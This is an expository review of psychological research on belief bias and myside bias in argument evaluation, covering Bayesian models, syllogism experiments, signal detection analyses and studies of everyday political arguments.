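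MacCoun adds that a threshold can justify different yes-or-no verdicts but not different estimates of how diagnostic the evidence is. This holds only if diagnosticity is measured by the likelihood ratio. MacCoun instead divides the probability of the data given the hypothesis by the overall probability of the data. This probability ratio legitimately varies with the prior, so two judges can differ on it without either being biased.

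### When the same evidence moves people apart

Two careful people can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, give the example of an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob both see that white is in the stronger position. Alice believes Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player, while Bob believes Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is the better player.

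Jern and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the evidence depends only on the hypothesis and both people agree on how. For it to happen, they must disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means, such as who is playing white. This is a more extreme version of the case of Anna and Ben, whose different views of the alternatives gave them different likelihood ratios.

Jern and colleagues use the idea to reinterpret an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979). Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't, and both groups became surer of their original views. Suppose each person assumed that researchers tend to find what they expect, and that most experts disagreed with her. She would then expect studies to contradict her view whether or not she was right, but a study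 supporting it would be hard to explain unless she was right. Reading one of each could therefore reasonably make her more confident.

That makes the participants' behaviour defensible only if they held both assumptions. Lord and colleagues had a different explanation. They objected mainly to people using the evidence to strengthen the same belief that had justified marking down the study they disagreed with. On that account, the participants counted their priors twice. It is also unclear how often people's views move apart in this way. MacCoun considers the evidence weak, partly because several later studies found the effect only in people's own reports of how much their views had changed.

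### A Bayesian model of myside bias

The defences so far leave the likelihood ratio unchanged or change it because of some other belief. In *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation*, Baccini and Hartmann (2022) propose a model in which the ratio depends on the prior for the claim itself. Myside bias is the tendency to overrate arguments for one's own opinions and underrate arguments against them. The model is meant to reproduce this bias, its absence in neutral people, and its greater strength in people with firmer beliefs.

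Baccini and Hartmann write the likelihood ratio the other way up. In the form used here, their formula is:

**perceived likelihood ratio = likelihood ratio × (1 + (prior odds)^γ) / 2**

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the distortion. Suppose it is 1/2, so we take the square root of the prior odds. Someone with a prior of 0.9 has odds of 9, so she multiplies every likelihood ratio by (1 + 3)/2, or 2. Someone with a prior of 0.1 multiplies it by 2/3, and someone at 0.5 leaves it unchanged. The believer therefore treats an argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 as if the ratio were 6, while the doubter treats it as if it were 2.

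Baccini and Hartmann point out that the order in which a judge hears arguments affects her if she follows this formula. Suppose she starts at 0.5 and hears an argument for the claim with a ratio of 4 and an argument against it with a ratio of 1/4. By Bayes' rule they cancel out. Under the formula, she ends at 0.60 if she hears the favourable argument first and at 0.43 if she hears it second.

Baccini and Hartmann argue that this can be rational because hearing the argument prompts the judge to ask whether the claim fits her background beliefs. She then updates on both the argument and the fact that the claim fits. With suitable probabilities for that fact, her posterior is exactly what the formula gives.

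The judge's background beliefs presumably helped to set her prior, so she is counting them twice unless the fit tells her something new. Baccini and Hartmann acknowledge that these beliefs also affect the prior, but reply that she is now considering the fit in light of the argument. In their model, however, the argument and the fit are independent once we know whether the claim is true. The size of the extra boost depends on her prior, not on what the argument says. Even an irrelevant remark, with a likelihood ratio of 1, would move a believer from 0.90 to 0.95, and a second one would move her to 0.98.

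The probabilities they choose also give odd results for someone who doubts the claim. They say that fitting with background beliefs should count in a claim's favour. But if her prior is 0.1 and γ is 1/2, their figures make a good fit more likely if the claim is false (0.95) than if it is true (0.63). Learning that the claim fits her other beliefs would therefore make her doubt it more, while a poor fit would count in its favour by about 7 to 1.

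Even with better probabilities, the model would justify the judge's final confidence but not her rating of the argument. The believer's perceived ratio of 6 is the product of 3 from the argument and 2 from the fit. If asked how much support the argument gives, she should still answer 3.

Baccini and Hartmann leave open whether people behave as the formula describes. They note that Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber make a contrary prediction. Mercier and Sperber hold that myside bias doesn't directly affect how people evaluate others' arguments, and that people can accept good arguments against their own position.

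## Experiments with syllogisms

It can be reasonable to mark down an argument because of its conclusion when rating its soundness, its source or the study behind it. To test for belief bias alone, experimenters need a question whose answer does not depend on whether the conclusion is true, such as whether a syllogism is valid. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked students this question about valid and invalid syllogisms with believable or unbelievable conclusions. The table gives their arguments about cigarettes, slightly reworded, and the percentage of students who accepted each kind of argument in the first experiment.

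| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. **(92%)** | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. **(46%)** |
| **Invalid** | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. **(92%)** | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. **(8%)** |

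The two conclusions use the same terms in a different order. On a seven-point scale of believability, other students gave "some addictive things are not cigarettes" an average rating of 6.25 and "some cigarettes are not addictive" 2.81.

The invalid arguments are harder to fault than they look. Suppose that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. Then some cigarettes are not addictive. But expensive cigarettes could still be the only addictive things in the world, so the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes does not follow, even though everyone knows it is true.

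Evans and his co-authors used only "no" and "some" in the premises to rule out an earlier explanation of belief bias. Some psychologists thought that much of the apparent bias came from people misreading premises by reversing them. Someone who hears "all flowers have petals" may take it to mean that everything with petals is a flower, which would make the roses argument valid. Reversing a statement with "no" or "some" doesn't change its meaning. For example, "no cigarettes are cheap" means the same as "no cheap things are cigarettes".

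Each of the 24 students judged one argument of each kind, each on a different topic. The premises were scattered through a passage of about 80 words that resembled a newspaper article. The instructions told students to assume that the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. When the conclusion was believable, 22 students accepted the valid argument and 22 accepted the invalid one. When it was unbelievable, 11 accepted the valid argument and two accepted the invalid one. A believable conclusion therefore raised acceptance by 11 students for valid arguments and by 20 for invalid ones.

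In a second experiment, with 64 students, one group saw the premises without the passages and showed the same pattern, so the effect was not due to the passages. In a third experiment, 32 students received stricter instructions to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the statements given. The instructions repeated this at the end. The students still accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 6% of those with unbelievable ones.

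A reviewer of the article also pointed out that a valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise, so students may have been reacting to an odd premise and not to the conclusion. But Evans and colleagues found that among students who worked from the premises to the conclusion while thinking aloud, 70% accepted the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. The odd premises did not stop most of these students from reasoning correctly.

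### Why belief matters more for invalid arguments

Psychologists have mostly tried to explain why belief affects judgments of invalid arguments more than judgments of valid ones. In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations, selective scrutiny and misinterpreted necessity.

According to selective scrutiny, people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. Validity should then make no difference when the conclusion is believable. This was true in the first experiment, where students accepted 92% of both valid and invalid arguments with believable conclusions. But in the second experiment they accepted 86% of the valid ones and 66% of the invalid ones, and in the third, 91% and 67%. The think-aloud records are also evidence against this explanation. If doubt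 prompts people to check the logic, more students should have gone on to the premises after an unbelievable conclusion than after a believable one. The proportions were 31% and 27%, a difference Evans and colleagues considered too small to explain the results.

According to the misinterpreted necessity account, people do look at the premises but don't fully grasp what "necessarily follows" means. When the premises neither prove a conclusion nor rule it out, people judge the argument by whether they believe the conclusion. This explains why belief has such a large effect on the invalid arguments, all of which leave their conclusions open. But it doesn't explain why belief also affects valid arguments, whose premises prove the conclusion. In the three experiments, students accepted valid arguments 46, 24 and 38 percentage points less often when the conclusion was unbelievable.

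The mental-models account holds that people reason by imagining a situation in which the premises are true and checking whether the conclusion is true there too. For the invalid argument with the believable conclusion, they might imagine a situation with some cheap cigarettes, some expensive addictive drugs, and nothing that is both addictive and cheap. Some addictive things in that situation are not cigarettes, so the conclusion is true there, and because it is also believable, they accept it without looking further. If the conclusion were unbelievable, they would try to imagine another situation in which the premises were true and the conclusion false, and they would often find one.

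Evans and others later proposed selective processing, in which people start from the conclusion. If they believe it, they look for a case where it is true along with the premises. If they don't, they look for a case where the premises are true and it is false. When an argument is invalid but its premises don't rule out the conclusion, both searches can succeed, so belief has a large effect.

Neither mental models nor selective processing easily explains why students so often rejected valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. A valid argument has no counterexample, so a student who searches carefully for one should accept the argument. Some students may have given up the search or never begun it. Across the three experiments, 68% of those who accepted a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion mentioned both premises when describing their reasoning, compared with 19% of those who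 rejected one.

Evans and colleagues also offered a more mundane explanation, which their experiments could not rule out. Their believable conclusions had an average rating of about 6.1 out of 7, close to the top of the scale, while their unbelievable ones averaged about 3.1, only one point below the middle. Participants may therefore have been more tempted to accept an invalid argument with a believable conclusion than to reject a valid one with an unbelievable conclusion.

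These theories generally predict that people will be better at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusions are unbelievable. Transitive-chain theory instead predicts that people will reason worse about unbelievable statements, because it holds that such statements are harder to keep in mind and combine.

### Quick answers

Many psychologists distinguish automatic thinking from thinking that requires working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. A common view is that belief provides a fast answer, which slower logical reasoning sometimes corrects. If so, people should show more belief bias when they have less time. Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005) reported this effect in *Rapid responding increases belief bias*. In *Memory, reasoning, and categorization*, Hayes, Heit and Rotello (2014) describe a related finding that people who had to decide quickly whether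 conclusions necessarily followed paid less attention to validity and more to how similar the premises and conclusions were.

If belief always came first, though, logic should not affect judgements about belief. Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016), in *When fast logic meets slow belief*, tested this with very short arguments. In one, students read that if a child is happy, then it cries, and were told to suppose that a child is happy. They then judged the conclusion that the child cries, which follows but is hard to believe. Students judged whether the conclusion was valid on half of the problems and whether it was believable on the other half. They did not know which judgement to make until the conclusion appeared.

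The analysis covered 43 students, after two were excluded because they seemed to have misunderstood the task. Students got 93% of the belief judgements right when logic and belief agreed, but only 63% when the two conflicted. They got 97% of the validity judgements right when logic and belief agreed, and 73% when they conflicted. Conflict therefore lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points for belief and 24 for validity, which suggests that logic interfered with judgements of belief at least as much as belief interfered with judgements of validity.

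The difference was not statistically significant with a harder pattern of argument, "if p then q; not q; therefore not p", where conflict reduced accuracy by 24 points for judgments of belief and 17 for judgments of logic. Trippas and colleagues conclude that people begin to process logic and belief at the same time, and that whichever is simpler to assess interferes more with the other. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning*, which draws on how long people spend inspecting the problems, also argues for parallel processing.

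The wording of the questions may have exaggerated the effect of logic. Even when students had to judge believability, the conclusion was phrased as "Does it follow that the child cries?", which is a question about validity. They had also just read a premise that contradicted what they knew about happy children. The experiment is better evidence that people can work out simple logic quickly than that logic would disturb ordinary judgements of whether something is true. Syllogisms like those about cigarettes are much harder, which gives belief more opportunity to interfere.

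### Sensitivity and criterion

A person may accept more bad arguments because she has become worse at recognising them or more willing to accept arguments in general. Psychologists use signal detection theory to tell these two explanations apart.

The theory assumes that each argument gives the judge an impression of its strength. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but impressions vary, so some invalid arguments seem stronger than some valid ones. The judge answers "valid" whenever the impression is stronger than a certain level, called her criterion. Her sensitivity is the difference between how strong valid and invalid arguments seem to her on average, measured in standard deviations. If she lowers her criterion, she accepts more arguments of both kinds, but her sensitivity stays the same.

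In the simplest version, impressions of valid and invalid arguments follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same spread. We can then calculate both quantities from the proportion of valid arguments she accepts, H, and the proportion of invalid arguments she accepts, F:

**sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)**

**criterion = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2**

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A criterion of 0 means the judge leans towards neither accepting nor rejecting, and a negative criterion means she leans towards accepting.

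For the believable conclusions in the first experiment, H and F were both 0.92, and z(0.92) is 1.41. Sensitivity was 1.41 − 1.41, or 0, and the criterion was −1.41. For the unbelievable conclusions, H was 0.46 and F was 0.08, and their z-scores are −0.10 and −1.41. Sensitivity was −0.10 + 1.41, or 1.31, and the criterion was 0.75. The table gives the same calculation for all three experiments.

| Experiment | Conclusion | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Sensitivity | Criterion |
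|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Believable | 92% | 92% | 0 | −1.41 |
| 1 | Unbelievable | 46% | 8% | 1.31 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Believable | 86% | 66% | 0.67 | −0.75 |
| 2 | Unbelievable | 62% | 13% | 1.43 | 0.41 |
| 3 | Believable | 91% | 67% | 0.90 | −0.89 |
| 3 | Unbelievable | 53% | 6% | 1.63 | 0.74 |

Going by these figures, students accepted believable conclusions more readily and were also worse at judging whether those conclusions followed from the premises. Researchers agree that believability affects how readily people accept a conclusion (their criterion), but they have disagreed for years about whether it also affects how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones (their sensitivity). Percentages like these cannot settle the question.

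The small number of answers makes the sensitivity estimates imprecise. If one more student in the first experiment had accepted the valid argument with a believable conclusion, and one fewer had accepted the invalid one, sensitivity for believable conclusions would have been 0.58 instead of 0.

Combining different people's answers also distorts the measure of sensitivity. Trippas and colleagues give the example of two people who each have a sensitivity of 1. The stricter one accepts 31% of valid arguments and 7% of invalid ones, while the more lenient one accepts 84% and 50%. Their combined rates are about 57% and 28%, which give a sensitivity of only 0.76. If people's criteria varied more for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones, combining their answers would make them look worse at judging arguments with believable conclusions, even if they were equally good at judging both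 kinds.

The calculation also depends on the assumption of equal spread. Suppose that in the first experiment impressions of valid arguments varied more than impressions of invalid ones, with a standard deviation 1.87 times as large. Suppose also that the average valid argument seemed 1.22 units stronger than the average invalid one, where a unit is the standard deviation for invalid arguments. A criterion 1.41 units below the invalid average would then produce acceptance rates of 92% for both valid and invalid arguments. Raising the criterion to 1.41 units above that average would produce rates of 46% for valid arguments and 8% for invalid ones. Evans and his co-authors found these same rates, but in this example belief changes only the criterion.

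### Does belief affect sensitivity?

For decades most researchers avoided these formulas. They measured how well people reasoned by subtracting the acceptance rate for invalid arguments from the rate for valid ones, and checked whether the difference was larger for unbelievable conclusions. But this difference changes with the criterion. A judge with a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion halfway between the two averages accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones, a difference of 38 points. If she lowers her criterion by one and a half standard deviations, she accepts 98% and 84%, and the difference falls to 14 points, though she can tell the arguments apart as well as before.

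Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) argued that this mistake had created the supposed effect of belief on reasoning. Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, give the acceptance rates from one of their experiments. Participants accepted 86% of valid arguments and 61% of invalid ones when the conclusion was believable, and 68% and 32% when it was unbelievable. The difference between valid and invalid arguments is 25 percentage points for believable conclusions and 36 for unbelievable ones, so people seem to have reasoned noticeably better about unbelievable conclusions. The formulas above give sensitivities of 0.80 and 0.94, which are much closer, and criteria of −0.68 and 0.

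Dube and his co-authors did not have to assume equal spread, because they also asked participants how confident they were in their answers. Confidence ratings show what a person would have done with a different criterion. Counting only the person's most confident "valid" answers as acceptances gives the rates for a strict criterion, and including less confident ones gives the rates for a more lenient criterion. Plotting the acceptance rate for valid arguments against the rate for invalid arguments at each level of confidence gives a curve. Better reasoners have higher curves, while a change of criterion only moves a person along the same curve.

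Subtracting percentages is a sound way to measure reasoning only if the plot is a straight line. Dube and his colleagues found that it was curved, and that the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell on the same curve. They concluded that belief changes people's readiness to accept an argument but not their ability to judge it. This was a problem for nearly every theory of belief bias, because those theories were meant to explain a difference in ability.

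Rotello and Heit use another of their experiments to show how easily a change of criterion can look like a conflict between logic and belief. The arguments were abstract, so participants had no prior beliefs about the conclusions. Half of the arguments were valid, but the experimenters told one group that 85% were valid and another that 15% were. The first group was more willing to accept the arguments. Rotello and Heit then analyzed the first group's answers as if the conclusions had been believable and the second group's as if they had been unbelievable. Accuracy was 74% where "logic and belief" agreed and 44% where they conflicted. Low accuracy on conflict problems is therefore weak evidence about how people reason, because any difference in willingness to accept arguments will produce it.

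Klauer and Kellen disputed the conclusion. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* (Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2014) summarises the exchange. Klauer and two colleagues had earlier proposed a model in which people either detect whether an argument is valid or guess, and belief could affect both. Dube and his co-authors objected that this model implied straight lines. Klauer and Kellen replied that models of this kind could also produce curves. Their revised version, in which belief affected both detection and guessing, fitted the data better than signal detection theory did. They also argued that the curve straightens when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they do in most experiments. Dube and his co-authors answered with simulations suggesting that the revised model fitted better only because it was more flexible.

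### The combined evidence

Trippas and colleagues tried to resolve the dispute by combining 22 datasets, four of them unpublished, from 993 participants who had rated their confidence. The data included each participant's answer to each argument, so the researchers could estimate differences between studies, participants and forms of syllogism instead of averaging over them.

They estimated sensitivity at 0.62 for believable conclusions (95% credible interval 0.46 to 0.78) and 0.67 for unbelievable ones (0.52 to 0.83). Their measure allows for unequal spread but is otherwise comparable to the sensitivities above. The data made a difference of practically zero about seven times as probable as it had been before. On average, people seem to judge validity about equally well whether or not they believe the conclusion, although the intervals are also consistent with a modest difference.

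The data also supported the assumption of equal spread. Impressions of valid arguments varied 1.06 times as much as impressions of invalid ones when conclusions were believable, and 1.09 times as much when they were unbelievable. Both intervals included 1. When Trippas and his co-authors deliberately ignored differences between participants and between forms of syllogism, the ratio for unbelievable conclusions rose to 1.21, and its interval excluded 1. They think this explains why earlier researchers had rejected the simple formulas.

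That makes the 1983 results harder to attribute to the criterion alone. The criterion could explain all three experiments only if impressions of valid arguments varied between 1.6 and 2 times as much as impressions of invalid ones, far more than the meta-analysis found. The apparent difference in sensitivity could still come from combining different people's answers or from the small samples. Or those students may really have reasoned better about the unbelievable conclusions, as some people seem to do.

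### Differences between people

One of the 22 studies had also given most of its participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems with tempting wrong answers. One version of a problem asks how long 5 workers need to make 5 widgets if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days. The correct answer is 100 days, because each worker takes 100 days to make one widget, but the tempting answer is 5. Trippas and colleagues called the 111 people who solved at least one problem "analytic" and the 71 who solved none "intuitive".

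The analytic group had a sensitivity of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. For the intuitive group, the figures were 0.49 and 0.55, so belief made little difference to how well they reasoned. Trippas and his co-authors suggest that analytic reasoners look for counterexamples to conclusions they doubt, as in the mental-models account, while intuitive reasoners find unbelievable statements harder to work with, as in transitive-chain theory. These opposite effects could cancel out in a mixed sample, but in this study the intuitive group's difference was much too small to cancel the analytic group's. The intuitive group was also poor at judging validity overall, which left less room for a difference to appear.

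Trippas, Handley and Verde gave 76 students 64 syllogisms each and measured their ability with a test of reasoning about visual patterns. Half the students read the syllogisms in an ordinary font and half in a pale, slanting script. With the ordinary font, students with higher ability had a sensitivity of 1.48 for unbelievable conclusions and 1.00 for believable ones, while those with lower ability had 0.60 and 0.56. The script made students worse at judging validity overall. It also removed nearly all of the difference between unbelievable and believable conclusions among students with higher ability, whose sensitivities were 0.76 and 0.74. The meta-analysis includes these data, so they are not independent support for it.

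Believability shifted the criterion more for less able students than for more able ones. Across both fonts, the less able students' criterion rose from −0.80 for believable conclusions to 0.26 for unbelievable ones, a change of 1.06, while the more able students' criterion rose from −0.41 to 0.01, a change of 0.42. The more able students were therefore less inclined to accept a conclusion just because they believed it, but how well they reasoned depended more on whether they had a reason to doubt it.

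An earlier study by the same three researchers, which Rotello and Heit cite, found that belief affected accuracy only for people of higher ability, with complex syllogisms and unlimited time. This fits selective processing quite well, because someone who is short of time or unable to construct a counterexample gains little from being suspicious. It also complicates the claim that rapid answers increase belief bias, because time pressure can reduce sensitivity and change the criterion at the same time, and a simple count of acceptances does not separate the two effects.

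### What a change of criterion means

Even when belief does not affect sensitivity, the formulas do not show why the criterion changes. People may demand less of an argument when they believe its conclusion. Or they may apply the same standard, but a believable conclusion may make valid and invalid arguments seem stronger by the same amount. Either would raise both acceptance rates in the same way.

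The difference matters when someone has to choose the better of two arguments instead of accepting or rejecting each one. If belief only lowers her standard for accepting an argument, she can still pick the one that seems stronger. If belief makes arguments seem stronger, she may choose a bad argument for a conclusion she believes over a good argument for one she doubts.

Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, tried to distinguish these explanations by asking people to judge syllogisms and rate their confidence. In one experiment each person saw both believable and unbelievable conclusions. In the other each person saw only one kind, so nobody had to switch standards from one argument to the next. Belief had about the same effect in both experiments, and they took this as evidence that it changes the standard people use to judge arguments. The evidence is indirect,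 because the same result could arise if believable conclusions made arguments seem stronger in both experiments.

### Judging without instructions to ignore the truth

People in these experiments knew they were supposed to ignore whether the conclusion was true. People who rate real answers usually aren't told to do this, and they are often right to care whether a conclusion is true.

This makes it hard to estimate the size of the effect in other judgements from experiments with syllogisms. Belief would probably have more influence on a rater who wasn't told to ignore the truth, but some of that influence would be legitimate. That 92% of students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions is therefore weak evidence of how often a rater would approve a flawed solution because she expected its answer. The range of arguments is also narrow, since all but one of the studies in the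 meta-analysis drew on the same 16 forms of syllogism.

In the third experiment of 1983, students read twice that they should answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed from the statements in the passage, yet their acceptance of invalid arguments still differed by 61 percentage points depending on whether the conclusion was believable. An organisation that wants raters to judge the reasoning in an answer should therefore not expect that telling them to disregard the conclusion will be enough.

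## Experiments with everyday arguments

Experiments with syllogisms may be a poor guide to how people judge arguments in newspapers or conversation. Thompson and Evans found in 2012 that people's belief bias with formal arguments did not predict their belief bias with informal ones, according to *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness* (Wolfe and Kurby, 2016).

### Relevant and irrelevant reasons

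Wolfe and Kurby wrote 40 one-sentence arguments about two claims: that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, and that television violence causes real violence. Half the arguments supported the claim and half opposed it, and half of each group gave a relevant reason. One relevant reason to think spanking doesn't work was that families who spank their young children spank them just as often when they are older. One irrelevant reason to think television violence doesn't cause real violence was that violent programmes contain mostly males. Wolfe and Kurby called an argument with a relevant reason "sound", a looser use of the word than in logic.

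Students had rated their belief in both claims in a survey near the start of the semester. Wolfe and Kurby invited only those with firm views on both topics to the first experiment, and 40 took part. The participants marked an argument "acceptable" if the reason supported the claim and "flawed" if it didn't.

Belief made no significant difference to sensitivity, or how well students told relevant reasons from irrelevant ones. But students used a more lenient criterion for calling an argument acceptable when they believed its claim, whether or not the reason was relevant. Agreement between belief and claim accounted for 13% of the variation in the criterion for arguments about spanking and 17% for arguments about television violence, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis.

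A shift like this can have a large effect when people are not very good at the task. Sensitivity for the television arguments averaged about 0.64. If belief lowered a student's criterion from 0.4 to 0 at that sensitivity, the share of relevant reasons she accepted would rise from 47% to 63%, and the share of irrelevant ones from 24% to 37%.

In the second experiment, with 118 students, those with no firm view were no better than the others at telling relevant reasons from irrelevant ones. The more strongly students believed a claim, the lower their criterion for arguments in its favour, with correlations of −0.42 for spanking and −0.30 for television violence. Their criterion for arguments against the claim rose with belief, but the correlations were weaker (0.24 and 0.14), and the second was not significant.

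In the third experiment, 173 students also answered 18 questions from a law school admissions test. Students with higher scores were somewhat better at recognising relevant reasons, but belief shifted their criterion about as much as everyone else's. Again, belief did not significantly affect sensitivity.

These results match the combined evidence on syllogisms, where belief also changed the criterion and had little or no average effect on sensitivity. But Wolfe and Kurby's measure of sensitivity was imprecise because each student judged only five relevant and five irrelevant reasons on each side of a topic. A modest effect of belief could therefore have gone undetected.

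### Does belief matter more than quality?

*For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2025) used longer arguments of the kind people read on social media. Participants first rated how true they found eight political claims, such as "Abortion should be legal", and then rated the quality of one argument about each. In the first two experiments, good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, while bad ones contained flaws such as circular reasoning or appeals to popularity.

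Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports that participants rated good arguments higher than bad ones but also preferred arguments that agreed with their beliefs. In the first experiment, the effect of belief was roughly three times as large as the effect of quality. Participants might have thought their opinions were relevant because the researchers had just asked for them, so in the second experiment half the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs. The order made no apparent difference.

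Two related experiments give enough detail to check the comparison between belief and quality. In the first, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, analysed ratings from 152 Americans. Participants rated their beliefs on a seven-point scale and the arguments on a six-point scale. Every argument was 75 words long and belonged to one of three types:

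- Good arguments gave evidence that consistently supported the conclusion.
- Inconsistent arguments gave evidence for the conclusion, then evidence against it, then more evidence for it.
- Authority-based arguments relied on a well-known person or organisation agreeing with the conclusion. One argued that abortion should be legal because President Joe Biden thought so.

On average, participants rated good arguments 0.79 points higher than inconsistent ones and 1.45 points higher than authority-based ones. Each step on the belief scale changed the rating by about 0.325 points, so the six steps from "extremely false" to "extremely true" changed it by about 1.95 points.

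Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) asked 112 Americans to rate how well the evidence supported each conclusion in the second experiment of *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*. Good arguments scored 0.68 points above inconsistent ones. Each step up the belief scale added 0.20 points, or 1.2 over the whole scale. (The paper prints this product as "0.29 x 6", but the slope it reports is 0.20, which gives 1.2.) Belief had about the same effect on good and inconsistent arguments.

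The table compares the two effects. The last column gives the number of steps on the belief scale that would change a rating as much as the difference in quality did.

| Experiment | Arguments compared | Effect of quality | Effect of belief, end to end | Belief ÷ quality | Equivalent steps of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Good and inconsistent | 0.79 | 1.95 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 2024 | Good and authority-based | 1.45 | 1.95 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
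| 2025 (112 people) | Good and inconsistent | 0.68 | 1.20 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

In the 2024 experiment, the effect of belief was either 2.5 or 1.3 times the effect of argument quality, depending on which bad arguments the researchers used for comparison, even though the participants and their beliefs were the same. Worse arguments would have lowered the ratio further. If the bad arguments had been 75 words of irrelevant remarks, quality might well have mattered more than belief.

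The comparison also uses the whole range of belief, from people who find a claim extremely false to people who find it extremely true. Between two people one step either side of the midpoint, belief would separate ratings by about 0.65 points in the 2024 experiment and 0.40 in the 2025 one. In each experiment, that is less than the difference between good and inconsistent arguments.

So there is no general answer to whether belief matters more than quality. The experiments show that belief has a substantial effect on ratings of political arguments, comparable to that of flaws the researchers considered serious. Deans-Browne and Singmann are more cautious in their abstract than in their title, concluding there that belief plays "at least as large a role" as quality.

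Participants also saw only one argument about each claim. Before the first experiment, 49 other people had compared the good and bad arguments side by side to check that the good ones seemed better. Differences in quality are probably harder to notice without such a comparison, so quality might have a larger effect when people choose between two arguments for the same conclusion.

### Do people judge arguments better when they agree?

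It is less clear whether belief affects how well people tell good everyday arguments from bad ones. In an earlier conference abstract, *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (2023), Deans-Browne and Singmann analysed one set of ratings in two ways. They first used a linear model, which assumes that each step of belief changes the rating by a constant amount, and found no interaction between belief and quality. They then divided the ratings into favourable and unfavourable ones, applied signal detection theory, and found that people discriminated better between good and bad arguments when their belief was stronger. This was unexpected because, in studies of syllogisms that report a difference, discrimination is usually worse when the conclusion is believable.

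As in the dispute over syllogisms, the result depends on the scale used to measure discrimination. Suppose people approve 55% of good arguments and 35% of bad ones when they doubt the claim, and 95% and 75% when they believe it. The difference is 20 percentage points in both cases, so a linear analysis of the percentages would find no interaction. But the signal detection formula gives a sensitivity of 0.51 for claims they doubt and 0.97 for claims they believe.

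Neither analysis is clearly right. The linear model treats the steps between ratings as equal, which they may not be, while dividing the ratings into two groups discards information. Belief raises ratings in both analyses, but any claim that it makes people better or worse judges of everyday arguments depends on which one is used.

### Searching for objections

Belief might affect ratings because people look harder for faults in arguments they disagree with. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, tested this with 54 students, who had stated their opinions on several issues four to six weeks earlier. The students read short arguments on both sides of seven issues. One argument for abolishing the death penalty was that innocent people might be executed, and one against was that an executed person can never commit another crime.

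Edwards and Smith told students to rate an argument's strength by how far the conclusion followed from the premise, not by whether the conclusion was true. Even so, on five of the seven issues, students rated arguments they disagreed with about half as strong as those they agreed with. They also spent significantly longer reading the arguments they disagreed with. The two exceptions were the execution of murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers, which Edwards and Smith thought were less familiar to the students.

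Next, students saw one conclusion for each issue and had three minutes to write down whatever came to mind. On the same five issues, those who disagreed with the conclusion wrote more objections to it than those who agreed. Some made the same objection twice in different words. For example, one student who supported adoption by gay couples wrote that these couples could provide as much care as heterosexual couples, and then that they could provide as much supervision and money.

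Edwards and Smith suggest that an unwelcome argument prompts people to search their memory for material against it, and that whatever they find lowers their rating of its strength. Some of that material may be fair criticism. For example, a student might object that life imprisonment also prevents most further crimes. But she might instead recall that executions are expensive. If she lowers her rating for that reason, she is judging the conclusion, because the expense is a reason to doubt that the death penalty should be kept but doesn't affect how well the premise supports keeping it.

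The students wrote their lists after rating the arguments and in response to the conclusions alone, so the lists are indirect evidence of what they were thinking during the rating. The reading times are more direct evidence, but people may take longer over a statement they disagree with simply because it surprises them.

Wolfe and Kurby found no sign that people judge unwelcome arguments more accurately, as might be expected if people examine such arguments more carefully. They suggest that greater scrutiny means demanding more relevance from any reason offered for a claim one doubts. Looking only for objections could have a similar effect, because it would turn up material against good and bad arguments alike.

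Edwards and Smith also asked how much emotion contributed to the bias. In a second experiment, 85 students with similar knowledge of the death penalty rated the argument about innocent people. Supporters of the death penalty rated the argument much lower than opponents did. The gap was somewhat wider among students with strong feelings, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Wolfe and Kurby likewise found no consistent link between bias and how important students considered a topic. Strong feelings may add to the effect, but most of it seems to come from belief.

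Another possible explanation is that readers who already believe a claim may know other evidence for it and, without realising, give the argument credit for that evidence. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues tested this with a surprise memory test. After rating the arguments, participants saw ten statements about each and said how confident they were of having read them. If participants had been adding evidence from their own knowledge, they should have been more confident of having read statements that agreed with their beliefs, including statements they had never seen.

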